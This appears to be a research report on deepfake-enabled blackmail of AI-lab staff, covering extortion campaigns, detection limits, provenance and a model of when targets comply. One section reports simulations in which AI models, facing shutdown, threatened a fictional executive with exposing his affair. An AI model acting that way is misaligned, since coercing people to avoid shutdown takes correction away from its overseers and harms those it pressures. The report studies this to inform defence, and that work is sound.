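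Surveys can include the many victims who never make a complaint. Wyss and colleagues cite a survey of 16,000 people by Umbach and colleagues in which 22.6 per cent had experienced some form of image-based sexual abuse, a category that includes real images and threats to share them. In a separate 2024 paper, Umbach and other colleagues did ask about synthetic images. Of the more than 16,000 adults they surveyed in ten countries, 2.2 per cent said that someone had made, shared or threatened to share a fake sexual image of them.

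The 2.2 per cent figure is the more relevant of the two, but it has weaknesses. Respondents answered before 2024, when the tools were worse and harder to find, and they couldn't report images they had never seen. The figure also covers all sorts of abuse, including images that someone made as a joke or for revenge and never used to demand anything.

South Korean police recorded 1,553 deepfake offences in a 2025 crackdown, about 35 per cent of all the online sex crimes they detected, according to The Korea Times' *As deepfake sex crimes surge, Korea's response struggles to keep pace* (2026). The figures don't show how many of these offences involved blackmail. Police caught 3,557 people in the whole crackdown, of whom 1,761 were teenagers.

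Many of the Korean victims also knew the people responsible. *My Body is Not Your Porn* (Cha, Jang and colleagues, 2026) describes groups exposed in 2024 on the messaging app Telegram, whose members fabricated sexual images of people from their own schools and other institutions. Victims came from more than 500 schools and included teachers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also found that the use of AI-generated content for blackmail and other crimes is well documented, but that there is limited systematic data on how common or serious the harm is. No published figure even approximates the number of people threatened with fabricated material because of their job, which is the figure a lab would need.

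### Mass threats to officials

In 2024, blackmailers chose targets by their jobs, sending manipulated sexual images to public officials in at least three places in Asia. The table draws on Gutzy Asia's *Extortion letters hit over 70 people in Singapore, including politicians* (2024), The Asia Business Daily's *Who Is the Next Target?* and a statement from Singapore's Ministry of Digital Development and Information, *Extortionary Emails with Deepfake Images Sent to the Public Service* (2024).

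| When (2024) | Who received the threats | Demand | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|
| March and April | More than 70 people in Singapore, including members of parliament | Money | One person paid S$20,000 |
| Early November | 30 local councillors in South Korea | About $50,000 in cryptocurrency | Police investigation; no payment reported |
| 23 November | Members of Hong Kong's Legislative Council | Not published, but the emails were similar to Singapore's | Not reported |
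| From 26 November | More than 100 recipients in over 30 Singapore government agencies | 50,000 USDT, a cryptocurrency worth about $50,000 | No losses reported by 28 November |

The spring threats in Singapore were letters sent to people's workplaces. The recipients included the foreign minister, Vivian Balakrishnan, according to Must Share News' *5 Cabinet ministers among over 100 S'pore civil servants extorted*. Chiu and Lim (2024) reported in *In Singapore, political office-holders, gov't agencies among over 100 victims of blackmail* that the senders switched to email in November and reached five cabinet ministers. Hospital staff also received the emails, according to the Ministry of Health's *Statement on Extortionary Emails Sent to Staff of Public Healthcare Institutions* (2024), which reported no losses.

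The senders did little research. The ministry found that all the November emails had the same text and the same supposed screenshot from a sex video, with a different face in each. The faces seemed to come from public sources such as LinkedIn. Singapore Police Force's *Police advisory on extortionary emails* (2024) says the emails went to work addresses. Many employees of AI labs have a photograph and a job title on LinkedIn, so a sender could find targets at a lab in the same way.

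The published descriptions of the images used in the 2024 campaigns don't prove that anyone used generative AI, although officials and journalists called them deepfakes. A photo editor could have pasted new faces onto the same picture twenty years ago. In the early 2010s, gangs in China's Hunan province took officials' portraits from government websites, added them to sexual images and sent the results with a demand for money. The 2024 campaigns add evidence about how people respond when they receive a fake at work.

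Very few recipients are known to have paid. In the spring campaign, only one of more than 70 did, but that payment came to nearly S$290 for every letter sent, far more than the postage. A sender can therefore profit even if almost everyone refuses, and an intelligence service that wants one set of credentials from a lab might accept similar odds.

The reported results probably understate how many people gave in. Singapore's ministry published its statement two days after the first emails arrived, and someone who paid quietly had no reason to tell the police. Korean police said some councillors might not have come forward.

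Targets could recognise the scam more easily because so many of them received the same message. A councillor in Daegu told reporters that he found the email in his inbox only after other young councillors had shared their experiences in a national group chat, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Evidence of Crime Exists, Contact Immediately*. By then he knew that the picture was part of a scam. An engineer who receives a fake made only for her would not have that reassurance, so the low payment rate in Singapore may not indicate whether she would pay.

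The senders in Singapore were more likely ordinary criminals reusing a template than people with a political motive, because the Korean and Singaporean demands were for almost the same amount and both used a picture of a man in bed with a woman. Some experts thought the senders might have wanted to destabilise Singapore's politics before an election, as The Express Tribune's *'Deepfake extortion plot could've destabilised Singapore's politics ahead of elections'* (2024) reported, but they offered no direct evidence. None of the official statements mentions a demand for documents, passwords or a favour.

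### Voices, documents and false evidence of crimes

Compromising material doesn't have to be sexual. The emails to Korean councillors claimed the sender had "evidence of your crimes", although the attached picture showed only a man and a woman together. A lab employee might be more frightened by a recording in which they seem to offer secrets to a competitor, or by messages that seem to show fraud.

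The clearest case of a cloned voice is a recording that spread in January 2024, in which Eric Eiswert, the principal of Pikesville High School near Baltimore, seemed to make racist and antisemitic remarks. The school authorities took him off duty, and he received so many threats that police watched his house. That April, police arrested the school's athletic director, Dazhon Darien, and said he had made the recording with AI because Eiswert was investigating him over the use of school money. Darien later took an Alford plea, in which a defendant accepts that prosecutors have enough evidence to convict but doesn't admit guilt, and received a four-month jail sentence.

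According to police, Darien was an insider who used fabricated material against a manager whose decision threatened him, and he needed only a short audio clip. He knew the school and its staff, which helped him write remarks that people would believe. The case was not blackmail, because nobody demanded anything from Eiswert.

A cloned voice can also make a threat against a relative seem real. Jennifer DeStefano, from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee in 2023 that a caller had claimed to be holding her daughter and demanded $1 million. She was sure she heard her daughter crying for help. The threat worked for only a few minutes, until she found out where her daughter was and that she was safe. DeStefano believed the voice was an AI clone, though nobody has publicly confirmed it.

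Fake documents and chats are harder to judge by looking at them because text has no face or voice, so their credibility depends heavily on where someone finds them. Indian police arrested the activist Rona Wilson in 2018 and said that his laptop contained letters about a plot to kill the prime minister, Narendra Modi. Arsenal Consulting, an American forensics firm working for Wilson's lawyers, reported in 2021 that an intruder had controlled the laptop for nearly two years and planted the letters. India's National Investigation Agency disputed this. Writing the letters did not require AI, but a language model could make such a forgery more convincing by imitating a person's writing style. The forger would still need access to the laptop to plant it.

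False evidence of a crime can mislead investigators even when it names nobody. OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Suspect Image Disrupts Murder Investigation in Tongyeong* (2026) describes an AI-generated picture of a supposed murder suspect that spread online during a police investigation in Tongyeong, South Korea. The police had to spend time telling the public that it was fake. Nobody was blackmailed, but a blackmailer could cite the case when threatening to put a real person's face in such a picture.

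### Blackmail by AI models in simulations

Anthropic ran a set of experiments to test whether an AI model would resort to blackmail by itself, though people sometimes cite them as evidence that AI has made blackmail more dangerous. Graves (2026) summarises them in *The Next Counterintelligence Problem Is Artificial*. In June 2025 Anthropic's researchers gave its Claude model control of an email account at a fictional company. The emails revealed that an executive called Kyle planned to shut the model down at 5 p.m., and that he was having an affair. Claude wrote to Kyle and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the shutdown.

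Anthropic then ran similar tests on 16 models from developers including OpenAI, Google and Meta, and most of them attempted blackmail in at least some runs. In one version of the test, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96 per cent of runs. In May 2026 Anthropic reported that the rate for a later model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was close to zero.

The experiments provide no evidence about fabricated material, because Kyle's affair was real within the story and the models had no need to invent anything. They also can't show whether a real executive would give in, because Kyle was fictional. The model tried to use blackmail to change a decision about what the company would do with an AI system, a demand that few human blackmailers have made in public cases.

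## Can a fake be disproved in time to matter?

A blackmail target who can prove that compromising material is fake has a better answer than a denial. How well this defense works depends on whether an expert can show that the material is fake, how long that takes, and whether the people the target cares about believe the result. Experts can expose some fakes but miss many of the newest ones. Proof can easily arrive after the blackmailer's deadline, and a fake can continue to harm the target even among people who know it is fake.

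### How often fakes fool people and software

Untrained viewers can no longer reliably recognise the best fakes. Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (*DF26*, 2026) showed about 118 volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, silent five-second clips of people speaking. The volunteers correctly identified 76.0 per cent of the real clips but only 52.6 per cent of the fakes made by seven recent AI models. They identified 74.5 and 69.8 per cent of the fakes from two other collections, which rely more on face swaps and animated faces.

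Some of the models made a clip by animating a single real frame, much as a blackmailer might start from a photograph on LinkedIn. These clips were the hardest to spot. Volunteers caught between 25 and 46 per cent of them, depending on the model. The volunteers also called 24 per cent of the real clips fake, so they were about as likely to call a real clip fake as one from the most convincing model.

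Results for still images are similar. *Can You Trust What You See?* (Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef, 2026) tested 136 people on the kind of photographs that turn up in consumer disputes, such as damaged goods and receipts. They were 64.8 per cent accurate overall, but only 48.5 and 51.0 per cent accurate for the two best image generators, which is no better than guessing. In *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025), 165 users averaged 54 per cent on a set of deliberately difficult pictures.

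People did better in *Seeing, Hearing, and Knowing Together* (2026), where they judged 72 per cent of deepfake videos and 79 per cent of real ones correctly. But they were equally confident about both, so a manager who feels sure about a recording may still be wrong. Viewers in these experiments generally judged strangers or objects. A husband or a close colleague might notice a wrong gesture or turn of phrase, though the experiments did not test that.

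Software has trouble with new fakes too. Shykula and colleagues ran nine recent detectors on their clips and measured how often each one gave a random fake a more suspicious score than a random real clip. Guessing would score 50 per cent. The detectors scored 76 to 94 per cent on one of the other collections, but 44 to 70 per cent on the new clips.

Tan and colleagues also tested four general-purpose AI models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models never called a real photograph fake, but on average they caught only 5.9 per cent of the fakes from the generator whose images were hardest to detect. An employee who uploads a fake to a chatbot and is told it looks genuine has learned almost nothing. Asking a second chatbot would not help much, because the four models tended to make the same mistakes. People mostly made different mistakes from the models, so people and models together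 could catch more fakes.

### Why accuracy falls outside the laboratory

Detectors learn the traces that particular generators leave, and a new generator may leave different ones. All nine detectors had learned from a 2019 collection of manipulated faces. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best of them on clips from one newer model, its score rose above 93 per cent for three commercial generators but stayed at about 70 per cent for a fourth. Retraining it on clips from a different model lowered its average score.

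Compression causes further errors because it removes some of the fine detail that detectors use. Messaging apps compress videos and images, and a screenshot can remove more detail. In *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe detectors' vulnerability to ordinary processing as largely unsolved. They also report error rates of up to 23 per cent for voice verification systems tested against high-quality synthetic speech.

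A blackmailer can also deliberately alter a file and choose how much of it the target sees. Shykula and colleagues, by contrast, used clean clips of a standard size and removed any with serious technical faults. A recording as dark as the supposed sex scene in the Hatcher video would give an examiner little to analyze.

Specialist software still has some advantage over people in spotting fakes. The animated clips that fooled the volunteers most often were among the easier ones for several detectors to identify, so the software must have picked up traces that people could not see.

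### What a detector's verdict establishes

The meaning of a detector's verdict depends on how likely the item was to be fake before testing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through one case in which a detector catches 70 per cent of fakes and wrongly flags 5 per cent of real items. Suppose an examiner runs that detector on 1,000 recordings, half of them fake.

The detector flags 350 of the fakes and 25 of the real recordings, so 93 per cent of the flagged recordings are fake. It passes the other 150 fakes along with 475 real recordings, so 24 per cent of the recordings that pass are fake.

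The table repeats the calculation for other starting points. It also includes a weaker detector that makes each kind of error 35.9 per cent of the time, as the best of the nine detectors did on the new clips.

| Share of items that are fake before testing | Better detector: fake if flagged | Better detector: fake if passed | Weaker detector: fake if flagged | Weaker detector: fake if passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
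| 10% | 61% | 3% | 17% | 6% |
| 50% | 93% | 24% | 64% | 36% |
| 90% | 99% | 74% | 94% | 83% |

In a real case, people will disagree about how likely the recording is to be fake before it is tested. A security team that has just seen twenty colleagues receive the same email might start at 90 per cent, and a spouse who already suspects an affair might start at 10 per cent. If the weaker detector flags the recording, the security team should be almost certain that it is fake, but the spouse should still think it is probably real.

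A pass is even easier to misread. If the security team's estimate of a 90 per cent chance that the recording is fake was reasonable, the recording is still probably fake after either detector has passed it. "No sign of manipulation" means only that the detector found none, and a lab that treats it as proof that the recording is real would be accusing an innocent employee in most such cases.

### Other ways to prove a fake

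A provenance record is a signed statement of a file's origin, attached to the file. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a group of technology and media companies, develops the main standard. A camera or editing program that follows the standard computes a digital fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the device and any edits, and signs the result with a cryptographic key. Anyone can later check the signature to see whether the file has changed.

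A valid camera signature is good evidence that a photograph is real, although the photographer could have staged the scene or photographed a screen. Some AI generators also sign their output, so a careless blackmailer might send a file whose signature marks it as synthetic.

A missing record is very weak evidence that a photograph is fake, because most genuine photographs don't have one and many apps remove it when somebody forwards the file. It would be stronger evidence if signing became common. Suppose again that there are 500 real and 500 fake recordings, and that forgers cannot produce a valid signature. If none of the real recordings are signed, an unsigned recording has a 50 per cent chance of being fake. The chance rises to 67 per cent if half of the real ones are signed, and to 91 per cent if nine in ten are.

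A missing signature may never be good evidence that a compromising recording is fake. Someone who secretly films a hotel room has no reason to sign the video, so an employer could learn little from the lack of a signature even if every phone signed its photographs. Zhang and colleagues add that provenance systems need coordination between institutions that does not yet exist.

The original picture a forger started from can be more persuasive than any technical report, because anyone can compare the two, as with the reused screenshot in the Singapore emails. But an image generator can also give someone a new pose, clothes and background, and then there may be no matching original.

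Phone records, building passes, receipts and witnesses can show that the target was somewhere else. They help only if the fake indicates a time or place, which a vague bedroom scene may not. For invented messages, the best evidence may be the messaging company's records, which the target may not be able to obtain without the police or a court.

These checks also require the target to give up some privacy. *Securing AI Agents in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes how people who need to prove that a real recording is real may have to hand over location histories and biometric data. An engineer who wants to prove that a recording is fake might likewise have to give her employer a phone full of private messages.

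Material that mixes true and fake parts is the hardest to rebut, because the true parts can be verified. If a researcher's conference trip was real and only the hotel-room recording is fake, her location history, the hotel bill and other guests would confirm that she and her colleague were there. Evidence that could clear her if the whole trip were invented now supports most of the blackmailer's story, and she has to prove that something did not happen in a private room. If she panics and denies everything, the first true detail that comes out will make the rest of her denial look like a lie. A detector may not help either, since most of a mixed file can be genuine.

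### How long does proof take?

The detection studies measured accuracy, not how long a forensic investigation takes, so the best evidence on speed comes from individual cases. Jennifer DeStefano found out within minutes that her daughter was safe. The Singapore government identified a common template within two days of the first emails. Police arrested the man accused of making the fake recording of Eric Eiswert, the school principal, about three months after it spread. Rona Wilson had been under arrest for more than two years when Arsenal Consulting reported that someone had planted the letters on his laptop.

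DeStefano and the Singapore officials got quick answers because they could check a simple fact or compare messages. Questions that depended on technical examination or a criminal investigation took months or years to answer. Disputes between experts can add to the delay. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), on the International Criminal Court, points out that a claim of fabrication can delay a case and force expensive arguments between experts even if it never convinces the judges.

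A blackmailer who wants a password can set a deadline of an hour. Unless someone is ready to examine the material right away, the target will have to decide before any expert has assessed it. Later proof that the material is fake can still limit the damage if the blackmailer publishes it, and it can help an employee who refused to comply.

### Do people believe someone who says a recording is fake?

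Most research on this question is about the liar's dividend, the benefit a guilty person can get by calling real evidence fake. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno ran five online experiments in 2021 and 2022 with 15,287 American adults. Participants read about or watched a real scandal in which one of four former politicians had said something offensive. Some then read an invented statement in which the politician dismissed the story as misinformation and either stressed how hard it is to know what is true or blamed opponents. In four of the experiments, the comparison group saw no response.

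When people had only read about the scandal, the false claims modestly increased support for the politician, by about 0.2 standard deviations. In the first experiment, about 44 per cent of those who saw no response said they would not support the politician, compared with 32 to 34 per cent of those who read a false claim.

Claims that a video was a deepfake mostly failed to raise support. Only one of four tests showed a significant increase, and that was for a statement blaming opponents, just after the November 2022 elections.

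A later experiment found that calling a real video a deepfake clearly benefited the politician in it. Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026), in *Deepfake! A Liar's Dividend for Audiovisual Material*, showed 182 German-speaking participants real footage of an American politician slurring a speech. Those who then read that the video was a deepfake rated the politician's leadership at a little over 4 out of 7, compared with about 3 among those who read an apology. They were also more likely to think someone had manipulated the video.

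People may have become more willing to doubt video by early 2024, when Grohmann and colleagues ran their experiment, but the two sets of results are not directly comparable. Grohmann and colleagues compared deepfake claims with an apology, which confirms the scandal and so may itself have lowered the politician's rating, whereas Schiff and her colleagues compared them with silence. The German study was also much smaller, and most of its participants were students.

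Both teams tested false denials, but an innocent employee would be making the same denial truthfully. The American results suggest that many people would not believe it. In the one experiment that asked directly whether the politician had made the remark, 44 per cent believed it when the politician did not respond, and about 35 per cent still believed it after a denial. Calling the story misinformation did not work significantly better than a simple denial. Participants in these experiments were not judging a friend or an employee, and the scandals did not involve sex or crime.

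### Harm that outlasts the correction

A viewer can accept that a video is fake and still hold it against the person in it. *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) tested this in three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In the first two, viewers watched a deepfake of a fictional local official admitting to taking a bribe. In the third, a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Some viewers first read a warning that the video was a deepfake.

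Without a warning, about 87 per cent of viewers judged the person guilty because of the video. With the warning, between 47 and 56 per cent still did, compared with only about 11 per cent of those who saw a version with noise covering the incriminating words. Even among viewers who said they believed the video was fake, about half relied on it. In the first experiment, warned viewers also rated the official as less suitable for a public job than viewers of the noisy version did.

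These results may exaggerate the effect. The official and the influencer were fictional, so some participants may have answered as they would about a film character, who can be guilty within an invented story. Clark and Lewandowsky acknowledge they cannot rule this out.

A fake witness can have a similar effect on someone who never appears on screen. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) gave 1,250 people in Britain a written account of a hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake in which a woman named a politician as the driver. A warning greatly reduced the effect, but viewers who read it still thought the politician more likely to be guilty than people who had not seen the video. They had been told only that the content was "likely to be false", so some remaining suspicion of the politician was reasonable.

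*Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake* (Petrova, 2026) reports on an experiment by Michael Hameleers and colleagues, who tested fake videos of two politicians, Nancy Pelosi and Sybrand Buma, on more than 3,000 adults in the United States and the Netherlands. Most viewers doubted the videos, and fact-checks made them doubt more, but the politicians' ratings still fell. Most of the damage had faded by the end of the week.

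An engineer might not recover so quickly. Viewers already knew a good deal about Pelosi, but a search for the engineer's name might bring up little except the fake.

### Whom does the target need to convince?

An employer can check a recording against travel records and what colleagues know, and it can decide to trust someone before an expert has finished analyzing the recording. The State Department did this for Hatcher. But an employer can also act on suspicion, as the school authorities did when they took Eiswert off duty.

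Some employers do not realise that the material might be fake. For *There is nothing fake about the harm* (2026), Flynn, Eaton and colleagues interviewed 15 Australians who had been targets of sexual deepfakes or threats to make them. One woman, whose images appeared on a fake OnlyFans page, found that one of her managers had followed the page and thought it was her side job. Another worried about how she would explain such an image to a company that ran background checks. The interviews do not show how often this happens.

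A partner may know the target's body, voice and habits better than any examiner, and can ask questions that a stranger could not. But a partner has no access to company logs and may care about facts that do not matter to an employer. If the material combines a fabricated bedroom scene with a real dinner that the target had kept quiet about, proving that the scene is fake will not end the dispute between them.

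Police can demand records from phone companies and websites, so they may be able to prove that material is fake when nobody else can. They can also be the most dangerous people to see a fake if they believe it or have a reason to accept it, as Barbereau's account of his arrest in Irkutsk shows. Some targets never ask the police for help. One woman told Flynn and colleagues that she did not want to explain herself to a male officer and did not know how she could prove the images were not of her.

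Many lab employees depend on a visa, but there is little direct evidence about how immigration officials treat recordings that may be fake. American law requires visa applicants to show that they qualify, and courts rarely review a consulate's refusal. An official who doubts a recording may therefore be able to refuse the visa without determining whether the recording is real, and the applicant may never learn that it played a part.

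The public is the hardest audience to correct, because nobody can be sure who has seen the fake or whether they saw the correction. Several of the women Flynn and colleagues interviewed feared that copies would survive any attempt to remove them. One imagined that an employer might find the image in 20 years and she would have to prove again that it was fake.

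## Does fabrication make blackmail stronger or weaker?

Even if no expert can disprove a fake before the blackmailer's deadline, the target can still refuse. Fabrication lets blackmailers threaten anyone, because they no longer need a real secret. But a fake is a weaker threat than a real secret, because the target can truthfully deny it and the blackmailer can make another one after the target complies.

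A fabricated threat is less likely to work on someone who has time to think. It is more dangerous if the target panics, if the first demand looks trivial, or if the fake could make the target lose their freedom or visa. A blackmailer can also make up for a low success rate by threatening many people.

### Two predictions about deepfakes

The law professors Chesney and Citron predicted in *Deepfakes* (2018) that blackmailers would use fake videos to get money or confidential information from people who thought the videos would be hard to disprove. Their law review article, *Deep Fakes*, extended the warning to people who would normally have little to fear from blackmail and who might hand over business secrets, for example. Such people might give in even if they expected to disprove the fake eventually, because the correction might not spread far or fast enough.

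The US Congressional Research Service's *Deep Fakes and National Security* (2023) similarly says that deepfakes could help someone blackmail elected officials or "individuals with access to classified information". Foreign intelligence operatives had already used deepfake photographs on false social media profiles to approach possible sources, though that is a way of recruiting people, not threatening them. Congress had also ordered an intelligence assessment of the threat deepfakes pose to members of the armed forces and their families.

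TechRadar's *Forget sextortion scams, we're more worried about deepfake ransomware* reported that the security company Trend Micro expected criminals to use deepfakes for blackmail because "a real image or video would be unnecessary". A mathematician at the NSA, the American signals intelligence agency, thought that tools for manipulating media were not new, but had become easier to use and were being used on a larger scale.

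Other writers expect fabrication to make blackmail weaker. In *Implications of Synthetic Media*, a post on a personal blog, Johnson (2022) describes first assuming that deepfakes would make blackmail easier and then deciding that they would make it harder. The argument is that once everyone knows how easy fakes are to make, a victim can dismiss even a genuine recording as fake. People sometimes call this blackmail inflation, because compromising material loses value as money does when a government prints too much.

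*In Defense of Deep Fakes*, an essay from the investment firm Slow Ventures, makes a related argument about privacy without mentioning blackmail. Keeping a secret completely is hard, so it may be easier to hide the truth among many believable lies. The Congressional Research Service's short briefing also describes the liar's dividend, so it contains both predictions.

The predictions are compatible, because one is about how many people a blackmailer can threaten and the other is about how well each threat works. But the claim that blackmail with images will become impossible is too strong. Johnson concedes that people could still judge a recording from its context, and there is usually some, such as a hotel bill or a friend who knew about the affair. Sextortion complaints to the FBI rose by more than half in 2024, when deepfakes were already well known. Those complaints measure attempts rather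 than payments, but criminals evidently still thought sextortion was worth trying.

Doubt about whether a recording is real can also hurt the person in it. In Gabon, opponents of President Ali Bongo said that a video meant to show he was healthy was a deepfake, and later used the video to help justify an attempted coup. Outside experts could not determine whether it was authentic. An engineer whose only alibi is a video call could have the same trouble proving it was real.

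Emmanuel Macron's 2017 campaign for the French presidency planted false documents in its own system so that nobody could be sure what was genuine. *Deep Fakes* describes how Russian hackers stole the campaign's documents, altered some of them and published the collection. The leak did little damage, but that may be partly because the hackers worked carelessly, found nothing very scandalous and left journalists time to spot the flaws. A private person, such as an engineer at a lab, would have more trouble using this defence because her family has probably only ever seen one fake of her, even if the public knows that fakes are common.

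### When does it make sense to comply?

A simple model can show how denial and the risk of further threats affect a target's choice. It is only an illustration with made-up numbers, and nobody has fitted it to real blackmail cases. A target who weighs the consequences complies if

(r − r′) × h × H > C

Here r is the chance that the blackmailer exposes her if she refuses, and r′ is the chance that she is exposed even if she complies. H is the harm she would suffer if everyone fully believed the material, and h is the share of H she would suffer given doubt about the material. C is the harm she would suffer from complying itself, including any punishment and later demands.

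Her expected loss is r × h × H if she refuses and r′ × h × H + C if she complies. She complies if the first is larger, which gives the formula above. Her decision therefore depends on how much complying reduces the chance of exposure. If the blackmailer is just as likely to publish either way, she has no reason to comply, however terrible the exposure would be.

The table sets H at 100 and C at 40.

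| Material | r | r′ | h | (r − r′) × h × H | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 45 | Complies |
| Fabricated | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.51 | 10.2 | Refuses |
| Fabricated, but everyone believes it | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1 | 20 | Refuses |
| Real, but people doubt it as much as a fake | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.51 | 25.5 | Refuses |

The value of 0.51 for h comes from Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments, where about half of the warned viewers still judged the person guilty. That is a share of viewers, but the share of harm also depends on who those viewers are. If the one person who believes the fake is the target's husband, h could be close to 1 for her.

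The third row shows that even a perfect fake can fail. Nobody doubts it, but the target refuses because complying would protect her too little. The fourth row shows blackmail inflation. The material is real and the blackmailer's promise is as good as before, but its release would now harm her less because people might doubt it, so she refuses.

Better detection would protect people from fakes, but it could also help a blackmailer who has a real recording. *Quantitative Models of Imperfect Deception in Network Security using Signaling Games* (Pawlick and Zhu, 2017) presents a general model in which the receiver of a message has some chance of detecting a lie. Detection always benefited the person being deceived, but it sometimes benefited the deceiver too. The model was made for computer networks, but something similar could happen with blackmail. If an employer can confirm that a recording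 is genuine, the target can no longer claim it is fake, and the situation in the fourth row becomes the one in the first.

Chesney and Citron imagined a more drastic way to expose fakes, in which a company continuously records a client's movements, messages and surroundings. Employers might require it. Such a record could quickly disprove a fake and so reduce h, but it would also contain the client's real secrets, and anyone who stole it could use them for blackmail.

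The blackmailer also has to guess how much damage the material would do. Someone who has watched a target for months may know what she is hiding and from whom, but someone who starts with her LinkedIn photograph doesn't know whether her husband would believe the fake or whether her manager would care. *Ransomware Negotiation* (2025) models criminals who steal a company's data and threaten to publish it. When they don't know how much the victim values the data, they expect to earn less and so demand less. By the same logic, a fabricator might start with a modest demand.

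### Why a promise to destroy a fake is worth little

Research on coercion between states is more useful for judging whether a blackmail threat will work than writing on the economics of blackmail, most of which is about why blackmail should be illegal. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote in 1966 that "the object of a threat is to give somebody a choice". The target therefore has to believe both that the blackmailer will carry out the threat if she refuses and that he will hold back if she complies.

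*Coercion and the Credibility of Assurances* (Cebul, Dafoe and Monteiro, 2021) reports a survey experiment about an imaginary dispute between the United States and China. Americans were more willing to accept China's demands when both its threats and its promises of restraint were credible. Making China more powerful strengthened its threats but weakened its promises, while a history of restraint made the promises more believable. Pauly (2025), in *The Art of Coercion*, finds that strong states coerce others successfully only about a third of the time, and argues that their targets often resist because they expect punishment whatever they do.

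A blackmailer with fabricated material has the same problem. He has nothing to hand over, unlike the blackmailer in an old film, who could give the victim the photographs and negatives to burn. Even if he deletes the file, he can make a new one in minutes, perhaps a worse one, and so can anyone else who has the target's photograph. He may also be anonymous, with no history of keeping promises. This is why, in the example, r′ is 0.6 for a fake and 0.3 for real material.

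Ransomware provides some evidence that victims care whether paying will get them what they were promised. In a traditional attack, criminals encrypt a company's files and sell it the key. *Dynamics of targeted ransomware negotiation* (2021) points out that victims are less willing to pay if a group's software has often failed to restore files, so criminals have a commercial reason to be reliable. A company can check whether the key works, but if the criminals have only stolen its data, it can buy only a promise to delete the copies and cannot check whether they kept it.

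Few companies now pay for that promise. In the third quarter of 2025, 19 per cent of victims paid when criminals had only stolen data, compared with 23 per cent across all types of attack. TechRadar's *The end of ransomware?* cites these figures from Coveware, a firm that helps companies respond to extortion. By the second quarter of 2026, the payment rate for data theft alone had fallen to a record low of 15 per cent. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) links the fall to victims' growing worry about what happens after they pay.

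In 2025 a criminal group called CL0P stole data from many companies that used Oracle's business software. The data was valuable and often sensitive, and victims generally could not work out what the group had taken. Coveware's *Why zero day downstream mass data extortion campaigns are losing their bite* (2026) says that in 2021 these conditions would have led many victims to pay, but the campaign was among CL0P's least successful. SecurityWeek reports that victims also rarely paid after two similar campaigns by another group, Shiny Hunters.

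Distrust may not be the only reason, because Coveware also credits better advice from lawyers, police and security specialists, according to SC Media's *Cyber extortion success rate declining*. An engineer who is blackmailed may not have the advisers that a company has. The figures also come from one firm's clients, who had already asked for help.

The ransomware cases also suggest that the model's r′ of 0.3 may be too low for real material. The stolen data was real, yet victims still didn't trust the promise to delete it, and a blackmailer can copy a real digital photograph as easily as a fake one. If r′ is higher, the gap between real and fabricated material is smaller than in the example.

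An intelligence service may also keep its promise out of self-interest, because an engineer it exposes will probably lose her access to the secrets she is supplying. If r′ is only 0.1 for a fake held by such a service, the result is 35.7, just below the harm of complying (C). But the service would stay quiet only while she was useful, so C should include years of further demands.

### When might a target comply with a fake?

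The model assumes that the target has time to compare the two losses, but a blackmailer will try to prevent that. *Taming the Ransomware Threats* (2024) describes how criminals list everything the victim could lose, set a deadline and present payment as a way to gain something. An engineer who panics may believe that complying will end the matter. If she therefore sets r′ to zero, the result for a fake rises from 10.2 to 40.8, just enough to make her comply. If she also assumes that everyone will believe the fake, the result rises to 80.

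A small first demand works even on someone who stays calm. If the downside of sending one harmless-looking file seems to her to be only 5, the fake threat's score of 10.2 is enough to make her send it. But sending the file gives the blackmailer real compromising material. If it has the same values as the real material in the table, the second threat scores 45 and she complies with a larger demand whose downside is 40, which the fake alone could not have made her do. She would avoid this by counting later demands as part of the downside of the first one, but she may not realise that there will be any.

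Shame can make the harm feel larger to the target than it would look to anyone else. Some people would find it painful just to know that colleagues had seen a sexual image of them, even if every colleague knew it was fake. Doubt does not reduce that kind of harm, so their h is close to 1. Their H may also be much higher than that of someone who could dismiss the image. Shame can also keep a target from talking to the colleague or friend who would have told her that the blackmailer's promise was worthless.

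Material that mixes true and false claims is harder to deny, so h might be 0.8 instead of 0.51. That raises the result only to 16, because the blackmailer can still remake the false part. The true part may do more damage by discouraging the target from reporting, since an investigation that exposes the fake could also reveal the truth.

False evidence of a serious crime can work as blackmail because the harm would be much greater. With the other numbers for a fake unchanged, the target would comply only if H exceeded about 392, nearly four times the harm in the original example. Nobody has measured how much worse people consider a child abuse charge than an exposed affair, but four times doesn't seem implausible. The harm can include a long prison term. A Russian court sentenced Barbereau to 15 years on evidence that he says is false.

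A visa holder may face greater harm and have less chance of correcting it. A refused visa could cost her a job, a home and perhaps her children's school. The visa interview could be what *Deep Fakes* calls a "decisional chokepoint", a short period in which someone makes an irreversible decision. If H is 250 and h is 0.9, the result is 45, the same as for real material against someone with a secure right to stay.

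### Five careful threats or five hundred careless ones

A fabricator can make up for a low success rate by sending more threats. Suppose a blackmailer researches five people and has a 10 per cent chance of success with each. On average, 0.5 of them will comply. If he instead sends a standard fake to 500 people, each with a 0.5 per cent chance of complying, the average is 2.5. The chance that at least one person complies is about 41 per cent in the small campaign and 92 per cent in the large one.

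The figure of 0.5 per cent is close to the known payment rate in the 2024 campaigns in Singapore and South Korea, where more than 200 people received threats and one is known to have paid. Those blackmailers wanted money, however, and people may be more or less willing to hand over secrets than money. A lab may also have far fewer than 500 people whose access makes them worth threatening.

A large campaign is much easier to discover, because one report can warn everyone else. The table shows the chance that nobody tells their employer or the police, assuming threatened employees decide independently. The reporting rate is the share who do tell.

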